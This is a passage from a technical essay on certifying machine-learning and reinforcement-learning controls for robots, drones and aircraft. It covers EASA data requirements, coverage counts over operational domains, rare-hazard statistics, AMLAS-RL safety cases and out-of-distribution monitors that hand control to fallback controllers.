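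Outliers, or unusual data points, need similar care. EASA lists keeping, capping and sometimes removing them among the normal steps of preparing data, but warns that people can introduce errors when they remove supposed outliers. If a log of careful driving contains a single collision, that collision is an outlier and also the log's only evidence of what a collision looks like. EASA also wants applicants to ensure that data still meet the requirements after every transformation. Such a check might have caught the four-hour intervals that reversed the order of glucose readings and insulin doses.

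Auditing the stored experience is less useful for a simulator. Much of it comes from early versions of the policy that could hardly drive, and each new version changes the mix of experience. With Gigaflow, an assessor would learn more from the rules that generated the journeys than from a sample of them. Its developers could state exactly which road users and reward settings the simulator drew from. From that, an assessor could largely judge whether the data are complete, but not whether a simulated pedestrian reacts like a real one.

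The term "environment" can also mislead. Under EASA's Objective LM-03, applicants should "qualify" the training environment in line with how much they rely on it. In reinforcement learning, "environment" means the world in which the policy acts, but in a neighbouring objective EASA describes it as hardware and software, which in supervised learning means the computers and programs that carry out the training. An applicant could therefore qualify its graphics processors without examining its simulator. The principle behind the objective suits simulators well, since a developer who relies on simulated braking distances without checking them on real roads needs stronger evidence that they are right. Researchers have begun to adapt assurance methods to such cases, for example in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025).

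### Rules on learning in operation

Under EASA's Issue 02, the applicant should confirm that the system cannot learn in operation, because the guidelines do not address such learning and EASA "will not" accept applications that use it "at this stage". If a hundred robots each kept learning on their own streets, they would soon have a hundred different policies, none of which the assessor had examined. The data requirements could not be met either, because no one can verify training data before it has been collected.

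A developer can still improve a frozen policy by collecting data in service, retraining, and submitting the new version for whatever assessment the change requires. A frozen policy can also adapt in a limited way. For example, one trained on many road surfaces may detect that the vehicle is slipping and brake earlier for the rest of the trip. This changes the policy's memory of the trip but not its weights, so it is not learning in operation as EASA defines it.

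The AI Act is more permissive. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 43 exempts changes from a new conformity assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the original assessment. This exemption suits a system that adjusts a few settings within fixed limits, but it is harder to see how a provider could describe in advance what a large network will learn from data from new streets.

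### The case for strict requirements, and the limits of completeness

There is a good argument for strict data requirements. EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. When nobody can read a network's weights, the data are one of the few places where people can see a mistake before it causes harm. A missing row for snow in a table, for example, is easy to find and correct before it leads to a robot sliding into traffic. Without strict requirements, a company is also likely to collect the cheapest data, which usually means more ordinary driving.

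The main objection is that nobody can show that a dataset is literally complete. Any list of conditions includes only those its writers thought of. EASA concedes that no one can codify every possible background in an image, and that reliable information about how often things occur is hard to get. It expects completeness to be assessed case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. Completeness is even harder to show for a policy, because the data must also include the policy's actions and their consequences.

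This objection defeats the Commission's 2021 wording but is much weaker against the adopted law, which requires completeness only as far as possible. The qualifiers create a different difficulty, because completeness depends on how finely the developer chooses to describe the operating world. If the ODD lists only "outdoor pavements", log A is complete. If it lists dry, rainy and snowy pavements, log A has a gap, and if it distinguishes fresh snow from refrozen slush, even log B may have one. An assessor can therefore find more gaps when a company describes its operating world carefully than when a competitor describes it carelessly. EASA's safeguard is the expert review in objective DA-07, which examines the description itself, so its value depends on whether reviewers are willing to send back an ODD that is too vague.

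## Measuring how much of an operational domain has been covered

Reviewers who accept a company's description of its operating world still need evidence that the data cover it. One way to check is to divide the ODD into small cells and count how many contain data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues did this at the German Aerospace Center for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), they report that 1.97 million rows of simulation data fell in only 2.62 percent of the relevant cells.

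### Dividing the domain into cells

The developer first chooses the parameters that describe the domain. EASA requires this description, but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to write it. VerticalCAS needs only five parameters. Stefani and colleagues divided the range of each into bins, and a cell is one combination of bins:

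| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time until closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The altitude bins are 30 feet deep, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Bins should be narrower where a small difference matters more to safety, but Stefani and colleagues gave each parameter bins of equal width for this demonstration. Multiplying the bin counts in the first column gives 55,296,000 cells. The second column gives 192,000, because the other aircraft always flew level in the simulations and the researchers chose to ignore the previous advice.

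With a longer list, a developer could merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Merging may hide a difference that matters, for example between light rain and freezing drizzle, so the developer should temporarily split the merged parameter and check for new dangerous behaviour.

The next step is to find dependencies between parameters and remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. The developer can confidently remove combinations that physics rules out. If a dependency is only a statistical pattern in past data, the combinations it excludes are unlikely rather than impossible, and the certification authority would have to agree to leave them out.

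VerticalCAS has a physical dependency between altitude and time. Two aircraft far apart in altitude can't collide if they pass each other in a few seconds. The largest altitude difference that still matters is

min( 1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × time left )

where 100 feet is the threshold for a near mid-air collision and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 630 feet. With more than 26 seconds left, the whole altitude range stays in. Stefani and colleagues also removed encounters in which the vertical gap was growing. Together the two rules cut the 192,000 cells to 76,416, a reduction of about 60 percent.

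The second rule is harder to defend than the first. The first, the altitude limit, allows for anything the pilot's aircraft could do in the time left, whereas the second assumes that the aircraft will continue as it is. Suppose the other aircraft is 500 feet above and 20 seconds away, and the pilot is descending slowly. The gap is growing, so the second rule excludes this cell from the count. But if the network mistakenly advised a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot's aircraft would gain about 500 feet in 20 seconds and reach the other's altitude just as they met. A test of a system that gives advice should therefore include such cells.

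### Counting the covered cells

The coverage ratio is

coverage = remaining cells with at least one data point / all remaining cells

and Stefani and colleagues consider coverage sufficient only when it equals 1. Before they removed any combinations, the data reached 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36 percent. Afterwards they reached 2,001 of 76,416, or 2.62 percent. Coverage fell because more than two-thirds of the cells with data were ones that the rules had removed.

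Coverage is low because the rows are concentrated in a small share of the cells, with an average of about 300 rows per covered cell. If the 1.97 million rows had been distributed uniformly at random across all 192,000 cells, only about seven cells would have stayed empty. The simulations came from earlier projects with other aims, so this is not a criticism of them, but it does show that the size of a dataset is a poor measure of its coverage.

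The count also produces a list of the 74,415 empty cells, which is probably its most useful result. A developer with a simulator can start a new encounter at each empty cell's altitudes and speeds, then repeat the count until no gaps remain. A developer relying on a log of real drives would have to stage the missing situations or wait for them to occur.

### Why a covered cell may still be dangerous

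A cell counts as covered once a single data point falls in it, whatever the network did there, even if the simulated aircraft collided. The network might also advise correctly at one point in the cell and wrongly 20 feet higher. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient. They cite an older model of software testing, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

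Counting the parts of a network that tests exercise doesn't show how much of the operational domain they cover. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the code their tests run, and code that never runs may reveal an unintended function or a missing requirement. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins, explains that this measure fails for neural networks because 100 percent is too easy to reach. The same arithmetic runs for nearly every input, so a few tests can execute all the code.

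Cofer also describes a collision-avoidance network from Boeing that was analysed with Marabou, a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away. When another aircraft approached head-on at the minimum distance, the network did not always turn away. A test at one point in that range could easily have missed the error.

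Such proofs are one kind of formal method, a mathematical technique for showing that a system has a stated property. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a joint project in which EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in aircraft equipment, for use by maintenance staff on the ground. Among other properties, they checked whether small changes in the input could cause large changes in the estimate. Formal methods complement a cell count because the count identifies where to look and a proof can then check every point there. But EASA found that the tools need further development before they can handle large networks.

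### How MLEAP and ForMuLA check the data

ForMuLA also included a check much like the cell count. According to Stefani and colleagues, the developer divides the ODD into subspaces and verifies that each contains enough examples. The report demonstrated this only on combinations of mission type and operating environment, and relied on visual inspection of a plot to judge the result. It didn't specify how small the subspaces should be.

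EASA commissioned a broader comparison from the MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reviews more than 80 sources on data quality and tests the most promising methods on aviation tasks. The consortium found that no single method was enough and that all of them gave "fuzzy" information that experts had to interpret.

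One of the more exhaustive methods searches for maximal uncovered patterns. A pattern fixes some parameters and leaves the others open, such as "snow, on any pavement, at any time of day". It is uncovered if the data contain fewer examples than a chosen threshold, and maximal if every broader pattern has enough. If a sidewalk robot has no logs from snow, the search would report snow as a single gap, whereas the cell count would list every combination of snow with pavement, slope and time of day separately. A single gap is much easier for an engineer to act on, but the method works best with a few parameters that have distinct categories.

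The methods also differ in which property they test:

| Method | What it measures | Property | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counting | Empty combinations of conditions | Completeness | Needs a short list of measurable parameters |
| Uncovered patterns | The broadest conditions with too few examples | Completeness | Becomes unwieldy with many parameters |
| Comparing distributions | Differences between frequencies in the data and in use | Representativeness | Needs the true frequencies |
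| Entropy | How evenly the data are spread | Neither directly | Ignores which conditions are missing |
| Neuron coverage | The share of a network's units that the data activate | Neither directly | Depends on the network as well as the data |

All the methods that use named conditions work only if someone has recorded those conditions. One of MLEAP's test cases uses a network to detect dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. Some of the photographs were taken indoors and others outdoors, where weather affects the light, but nobody had labelled which were which. An assessor would have had to go through the photographs to count the outdoor ones.

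Another test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had already computed tables of advice for 600 million combinations of seven parameters, and the network was meant to reproduce these tables in less than their two gigabytes of memory. In this case a developer can check every listed input, but the network also gives advice for inputs between the listed points, and it will copy any mistake in the tables.

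### Separate tests for completeness and representativeness

Completeness tests check for cells with little or no data, and can be run without knowing how common each condition is. Representativeness tests compare frequencies with a reference distribution, but the MLEAP Consortium notes that the true distribution is usually unknown.

Of the four weather logs, log A nearly matches operation but has no snow. A chi-squared test, which compares counts with expected proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.6, so it provides no evidence of a mismatch. A hundred trips are too few for the absence of snow to be statistically significant, but a completeness test does detect it.

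Entropy can be misleading for both purposes. It is highest when every condition is equally common, so log B, with a third of its trips in each kind of weather, scores close to the maximum of 1.58 bits. Log C matches operation exactly and includes snow but scores only 0.52, while log D, which is half dry and half rainy, scores 1.0. A developer who used entropy to choose between logs C and D would choose log D, even though it has no snow.

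### Conditions that nobody listed

Cell counts can also go wrong because the list of parameters is incomplete or the data contain errors. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort the data a system may meet into categories. Their example is a network that works during take-off, with an ODD of speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes up to 15,000 feet. The last column below applies their categories to a cell count:

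| Category | Take-off example | Effect on a cell count |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft | Counted correctly |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.4 at 5,000 ft | Shares a cell with less extreme data |
| Corner case: several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at the lowest altitude | Shares a cell with less extreme data |
| Outlier: outside the ODD | A heavy cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5 | Falls outside every cell |
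| Inlier: an error that looks normal | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft | Fills the wrong cell |
| Novelty: looks normal, but an unlisted parameter differs | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Fills a cell that should count as a gap |

Before counting corner cases, a developer should remove those that can't occur. For example, an aircraft can't stand still on a runway at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high.

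Novelties are the most troublesome category. In the example, the ODD leaves out air temperature, so the network treats take-off in warm air like take-off in the cooler air it trained on. Kaakai and colleagues point out that monitoring in service may not catch this. If the system could detect the difference, the developer would presumably have listed the parameter. Outliers can also reveal an error in the ODD rather than in the data, for example if cargo aircraft regularly take off faster than Mach 0.4.

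### What happens with ten parameters

Adding parameters to avoid novelties quickly makes the number of combinations unmanageable. Ten parameters with ten bins each make ten billion combinations, which would take a simulator 317 years to test at one per second. The 900,000 samples from fifty hours of driving could cover at most 0.009 percent of them. Doubling the bins to twenty per parameter would multiply the number of combinations by about a thousand. Even with ten bins, rules that remove 60 percent of combinations, as in the VerticalCAS study, would leave four billion.

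Checking each parameter separately is far easier than checking combinations, but it proves little about how much of the domain is covered. Latin hypercube sampling, which the ForMuLA report used, places test points so that each slice of every parameter's range contains one. With ten parameters and ten slices each, ten points cover every slice of every parameter but only ten of the ten billion combinations of slices.

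A compromise is to cover every combination of values for each pair of parameters. The 45 pairs have 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in all, and each test covers 45 of them, so this takes at least 100 tests, and in practice somewhat more. Covering every combination for each set of three parameters takes at least 1,000. Covering pairs reveals that a robot fails on snowy slopes, but even the larger set of tests may miss a failure that occurs only on snowy slopes in low sun with a heavy load.

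Stefani and colleagues expect merged parameters, wider bins for less critical conditions and statistical rules to keep larger domains manageable. They have not yet demonstrated this, and each step requires someone to judge what is safe to ignore. Cofer's presentation is more cautious and recommends high-resolution testing of the input domain only for some low-complexity systems.

### Estimating the chance of something new

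Good-Turing estimation addresses the conditions that nobody listed. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. Suppose a company sorts 10,000 encounters from its robots' trips into types, such as "cyclist overtaking on a narrow pavement", and 150 types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet seen is

types seen exactly once / total encounters = 150 / 10,000 = 1.5 percent

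This works because removing one encounter from the log leaves its type missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the sole example of that type. That is true of 150 of the 10,000 encounters, so a randomly chosen encounter would have been of a new type 1.5 percent of the time.

If each encounter has a 1.5 percent chance of being an unseen type, the probability of meeting at least one unseen type over the next 100 encounters is about 78 percent. The estimate doesn't predict what the new types will be or whether they will be dangerous. A robot may handle a new type well, and it may also fail in a familiar one.

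The result also depends on how finely the company defines its types. If every camera image is its own type, every type appears once and the estimate is 100 percent. If the only types are "person nearby" and "nobody nearby", the estimate will soon be zero. An assessor should therefore ask for the definitions before looking at the percentage. Ideally, the company should settle them before it collects the data.

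The method also assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones, so it needs a representative sample. If the company has added rare situations to its training data, the number of types seen once no longer reflects how often new types appear on the street. To use the method, the company would have to keep a separate, unaltered record of ordinary operation.

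### What a record without failures proves

The rule of three applies when a failure has never happened. If *n* independent trials contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures at a true rate *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 encounters without a collision, the company can claim a rate below 3 in 10,000. To show that a car has fewer crashes than the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, it would have to drive about 2.5 million km without one. For large passenger aircraft, regulators generally expect catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying alone would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years.

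The 0.03 percent limit assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the 10,000 encounters come from 100 trips, and everything that decides whether the robot fails, such as ice or a dirty camera, stays the same throughout a trip. The company then has 100 independent trials rather than 10,000, and the limit rises to 3 percent. Robots that run the same software can also all fail in the same way, so a new kind of electric scooter could cause failures across a whole fleet in the scooter's first week on the streets.

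The trials must also match the conditions and robot behaviour expected in operation. Ten thousand collision-free trips in summer don't establish an upper bound on the collision rate in snow, and the count of trips must restart from zero after a software update that changes the robot's behaviour.

### Long-tailed hazards

Hazards are long-tailed when many kinds, each very rare, are together fairly common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard and each occurs once in a million trips. A robot then meets some hazard about once in 1,000 trips. After 100,000 trips, a company will have recorded about 100 hazardous encounters, of about 95 different kinds. If its engineers fix the robot's response to all 95, about 905 kinds remain, and the next 100,000 trips will include about 90 encounters with kinds the company has never seen.

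If the same danger came from a single kind of hazard that occurred once in 1,000 trips, the company would probably find it within the first few thousand trips and could then eliminate the danger entirely. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by incidents per trip, but they can be by the Good-Turing estimate. In the long-tailed case, about 90 kinds appear exactly once in 100,000 trips, which gives a correct estimate that 0.09 percent of future trips will involve a new kind. In the single-hazard case, the estimate is zero.

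Collecting more of the same data reveals the remaining rare hazards slowly. The company would need three million trips for a 95 percent chance of encountering any particular kind of hazard, and about 50 of the 1,000 kinds would still be missing from the data. In practice, some hazards are far rarer than others, so the last ones would take even longer to find. Engineers can anticipate and simulate some of them, but the robot must also be able to stop safely in situations that nobody anticipated.

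### Why a policy needs more than a map of states

Most of these methods were developed for systems that classify or estimate something, and the MLEAP Consortium explicitly leaves out reinforcement learning. A policy makes a sequence of decisions, so the same cell can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before. In VerticalCAS, for example, one parameter is the previous advice, which is included to keep the advice consistent. Stefani and colleagues reduced this parameter to one bin. A faulty network might tell the pilot to climb, then descend, then climb again, even though each situation falls in a covered cell and each piece of advice would have been reasonable on its own.

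Restoring the nine kinds of previous advice would raise the number of cells from 76,416 to 687,744. Training data also need to show what follows from different advice in the same situation, and including the nine possible choices raises the total to about 6.2 million. These cells still cover only two decisions in a row. ACAS Xu has five possible instructions, so ten decisions allow nearly ten million sequences from a single starting point. Nobody can test them all, so it is important to find the sequences that the policy actually produces.

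Those sequences change with the policy. Suppose an older controller issues a climb instruction 30 seconds before the closest approach, while a new network issues it 15 seconds before. With ten seconds left, aircraft under the old controller are already well separated, but those under the new network are still close together. A dataset from the old controller would have few examples of the cells that the new network's aircraft pass through when they are in the most danger.

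A developer can address this by running the new policy in a simulator and measuring how many of its steps fall in cells that the training data cover. The coverage coefficient similarly compares a dataset with one particular policy. A dataset might cover 95 percent of all cells while the policy spends a third of its time in the other 5 percent. The 2.62 percent in the VerticalCAS study could include most of the cells that a given network visits, but a safety test would still need to cover the rare cells.

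Starting a simulation directly in an empty cell lets the developer count that cell as covered, but it skips the events that would lead there. If the policy uses a memory of earlier observations, that memory will be empty, and the policy may act differently than it would after 40 seconds of a real encounter. Where the policy can reach the cell itself, it is better to start the simulation earlier and let it do so. After retraining, the developer has to run these encounters again, because the new policy will take the aircraft through different cells.

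## Building a safety argument when training data are incomplete

Developers can't fill every gap in a robot's training data, so they have to argue that the robot is safe despite the gaps. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. They can explain why a particular gap doesn't matter, or show that the robot will recognise situations its training missed and respond safely.

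### Bragg and Habli's argument from safe states

In 2018, Bragg and Habli proposed an outline safety case for reinforcement learning that hardly mentions training data. Its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and four further claims support it:

- The system is currently in a safe configuration.
- It can change its configuration without introducing new hazards.
- If it can't do that, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
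- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

A fail-safe state is a predefined condition with limited functions, such as a robot standing still at the edge of the pavement. Bragg and Habli considered systems that learn in operation, where a change of configuration meant a change in what the system had learned. The same outline can apply to a frozen policy if the change of configuration is a switch to another controller. For unexpected snow, the company could claim that the robot switches to a slow, hand-written program and parks if that program can't handle the conditions.

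Moving to a safe state can be dangerous even if the state itself is safe. A robot that stops halfway across a road is a hazard, even if it would be harmless parked elsewhere. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that keeps control until its speed and surroundings allow a human driver to take over.

The robot must also detect a problem while it still has time to respond. Bragg and Habli therefore want developers to count past accidents and also find leading indicators, which are signs that a system is approaching an unsafe state. They give no evidence for the four claims, because their paper covers only the structure of the argument.

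### The four data properties in AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe in much more detail what evidence to collect. AMLAS has six stages, from the system's safety requirements to deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety case. In the data stage, developers write requirements for four properties:

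| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the data match the intended operating domain | Road images from the height of the vehicle's camera, not from the air |
| Completeness | How much of the domain's variation the data cover | Images from all times of day, in sunlight, cloud and street lighting |
| Accuracy | Whether the data and labels are correct | Every pedestrian's position marked at the point nearest the road |
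| Balance | Whether the samples have a suitable distribution | Enough women as well as men in a medical dataset |

One model for detecting acute kidney failure was trained on data that were 93.6 percent from men. A dataset with equal numbers of every road sign is balanced, but it isn't representative in EASA's sense if some signs are rare on the road. Under AMLAS, developers choose a distribution that suits the safety requirements and justify it, which makes oversampling fairly easy to defend. *Sufficiency of training data*, a separate guidance page from the University of York, has the objective that training data be "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment, whether they come from a simulator or from operation.

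AMLAS doesn't require the data to be literally complete either. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that must recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A count might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't have complete data, but they expect developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem.

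An explanation for a gap in the training data should give some reason to think the gap is safe. For example, a developer could show that the network recognises half-hidden signs in light rain at every other time of day, which is some reason to expect it to recognise them in the early morning. The cost of collecting more images explains why the gap exists, but it isn't evidence that the gap is safe.

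AMLAS also requires a verification dataset that the developers never see. An independent team collects it to try to break the model, for example by combining fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. If developers knew the test examples, they could train a model to pass them without fixing the wider weakness.

### Plans instead of datasets

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, where datasets exist before training. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it into AMLAS-RL, for policies that generate their own data. AMLAS-RL applies the four data properties to the process that produces experience. A simulator must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and provide the same kind of sensor input as the deployed system (relevance). The agent must also explore widely during training and revisit states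 where appropriate (balance).

In place of three datasets, the data stage produces three plans:

- **Training plan:** which simulator to use, how episodes begin and end, and how the developers will track progress.
- **Internal test plan:** how the developers will evaluate the trained policy.
- **Verification plan:** how an independent team will look for failures, which the developers don't see.

An assessor can review the training plan before training starts, when changes are still easy to make. However, the plan doesn't show whether the policy explored as intended. The reward also affects which states a policy visits, as the researchers acknowledge, but developers following AMLAS-RL don't design it until the next stage. For example, a simulator might place obstacles at random, but the policy might learn early on to avoid narrow gaps and so collect little experience of them. The assessor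 therefore also needs a record of the states the policy visited during training.

### A simulated delivery vehicle

The researchers demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. Its surroundings contain one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. It has three safety requirements:

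1. It reaches the destination with energy left on at least 60 percent of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
3. It collides with the obstacle on at most 10 percent of missions.

The training plan set an initial 500 episodes with objects in random positions. The policy earned rewards for getting closer to the destination and incurred penalties of 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The developers then ran 1,000 trials. The verification team ran 500 general trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also calculated the same quantities from a mathematical model of the vehicle.

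| | Internal trials | General verification | Near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The researchers conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise going back to the data stage to revise the three plans. The near-obstacle trials were useful because an average over random starting positions can hide poor performance from some positions.

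### What the trials establish

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In the general trials, 304 of 500 missions reached the destination. A 95 percent interval for the true success rate is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of trials. This gives 56.5 to 65.1 percent, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8 percent, the team would need about 14,300 trials to lift the bottom of the interval to 60. Improving the vehicle would be more practical, since a success rate of 70 percent in 500 trials would meet the requirement clearly.

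The failure near the obstacle is equally uncertain, because the interval for 144 successes in 250 trials is 51.5 to 63.7 percent, which also includes 60. It is also unclear from the first requirement which missions the 60 percent applies to. If it applies to missions with random starting positions, 57.6 percent near the obstacle is not necessarily a violation, because easier missions can make up for it. If it applies to every kind of starting position, the general trials can't show that the vehicle complies.

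The collision results are more convincing. With 27 collisions in 500 general trials, the interval is 3.4 to 7.4 percent, well below the limit of 10 percent. Near the obstacle it is 4.3 to 10.9 percent, so the collision rate there could exceed the limit. The developers' figure of 7.56 percent can't be exactly right, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

For the unsafe zones, the researchers compare an average with a limit of 20 timesteps that applies to each mission. The average would still have been about 15.5 if nearly three-quarters of the missions had spent 21 timesteps in unsafe zones and the rest none, so most missions could have broken the limit. The near-obstacle average of 23.48 does prove that some missions broke it, because an average can't exceed 20 if every value is 20 or less. The researchers should have counted the missions that went over the limit. Even if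 they had found none in 500, the rule of three would only have let them conclude that the violation rate was below 0.6 percent.

### Checking a mathematical model of the vehicle

The last column of the table comes from model checking, a way to calculate whether a mathematical model has a stated property. The verification team simplified the vehicle's situation to its energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it was travelling, inside a zone, in collision or at the destination. It estimated the probability of each change from one situation to another by running 5,000 trials. The intended properties were:

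P(reach the destination with energy left) ≥ 0.6

P(collide with the obstacle) ≤ 0.1

with a separate calculation of the expected time in unsafe zones.

The published formulas swap the labels for the destination and a collision. As written, they would require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 percent of missions and reach its destination on at most 10 percent. The published reward formula also has a sign error that would reward collisions. The results suggest that the software used the intended versions, but an assessor should check the code, because a model checker cannot detect that a property was specified incorrectly.

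The calculation is exact for the model, but the model's accuracy is limited by the 5,000 trials. If 60.4 percent of those missions succeeded, the interval would be 59.0 to 61.8 percent, which still includes values below the requirement. The simplified situation also leaves out the vehicle's direction and its distance from the destination. The model can therefore represent a vehicle about to arrive and one driving away as the same situation, and it may combine steps into sequences that no real mission would contain. The model matches the direct trials on the overall success rate, but this is little reason to trust its results for rare sequences.

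None of these tests involves a simulation gap, because the vehicle and its environment exist only in the simulator. The researchers state that the simulator captures both perfectly, which is true only for this reason. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

### Adding a missing condition to training

If tests reveal a gap, the developer can often add the missing condition and retrain. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), a presentation on work for the US Army, describes this for a drone that navigates around obstacles. Because one network does everything from sensing to steering, the researchers begin their hazard analysis by dividing the flight into subtasks. They then identify how an action could be unsafe in each one. The drone might fail to act, act in the wrong context, act too early or late, or stop acting too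 soon.

They then disturb the simulation to find out when these failures happen. The drone succeeded every time in normal conditions, 90 percent of the time with a new type of obstacle, and 55 percent of the time in heavy wind. After the developers added wind to the training, success in heavy wind rose to 95 percent.

Senczyszyn and colleagues don't give the number of flights. All their success rates are multiples of 5 percent, so they could come from as few as 20 flights per condition. With 20 flights, the improvement from 11 successes to 19 would probably still be real. But the 95 percent confidence interval for 19 out of 20 extends down to about 75 percent, which would be a weak basis for a safety claim.

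After the drone is retrained in wind, the wind test measures its performance in a familiar condition. The testers therefore need a different disturbance to measure how it handles a condition that its training missed. They should also rerun the earlier tests, because learning to fly in wind might have made the drone worse at avoiding the new obstacles. Another listed countermeasure is to limit what the drone may do, for example by keeping it on the ground in heavy wind. This may be the better choice if the company rarely needs to fly in such weather.

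### Detecting what training missed

The drone developers could add wind because they had thought of it. For conditions that nobody thought of, a company can add a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations (out-of-distribution detection) and hands control to a simpler fallback controller.

A situation can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may include too few examples for the car to recognise it. A check that the car is in Europe would therefore catch the problem with the Chinese sign but miss the problem with the rare European one.

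Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable requirement for the monitor, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate. They also note that detecting unfamiliar situations is harder in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because no labels separate them from familiar ones. Each observation in an abnormal sequence may look normal. For example, if a robot on ice turns its wheels but keeps going straight, its position and speed might be normal, and only its response to the steering is abnormal.

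### Three signals for handing over control

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of this approach, compared three warning signals in video streaming. A learned policy chose the picture quality for each few seconds of video, and the fallback was a simple rule that already worked well on many networks. The signals were:

- **Unfamiliar states:** recent network speeds looked unlike those in training.
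- **Disagreement about actions:** five policies, trained in the same way from different random starting points, chose different actions.
- **Disagreement about values:** five networks gave different estimates of the same policy's future reward.

The tests covered 30 combinations in which the policy trained on one type of network and ran on another. Without a fallback, the policy usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random. Each of the three signals improved the policy's average, median and worst results.

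Disagreement about actions was the least useful signal, and its average result was still worse than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that good policies can choose different actions even in familiar conditions, as two good drivers might pass a tree on opposite sides. They had set the thresholds so that all three monitors performed equally well on familiar networks, which meant tolerating a lot of disagreement about actions. Detecting unfamiliar states gave the best average and worst-case results, while disagreement about values gave the highest peak performance.

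Every monitor also made the policy perform worse on familiar networks, because the policy sometimes handed control to the fallback when it didn't need to. Video streaming is a very forgiving test, since the fallback can take over at any moment and the worst outcome is a blurred or frozen picture.

### Alarms that come too late

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent an accident. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. Then they changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted it as an accident if the arm dropped the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

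They compared three detectors. One measured how far the current state was from any state in the training data, and one predicted the next few states from earlier ones. The third, PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action, and raised an alarm if the prediction was too far off.

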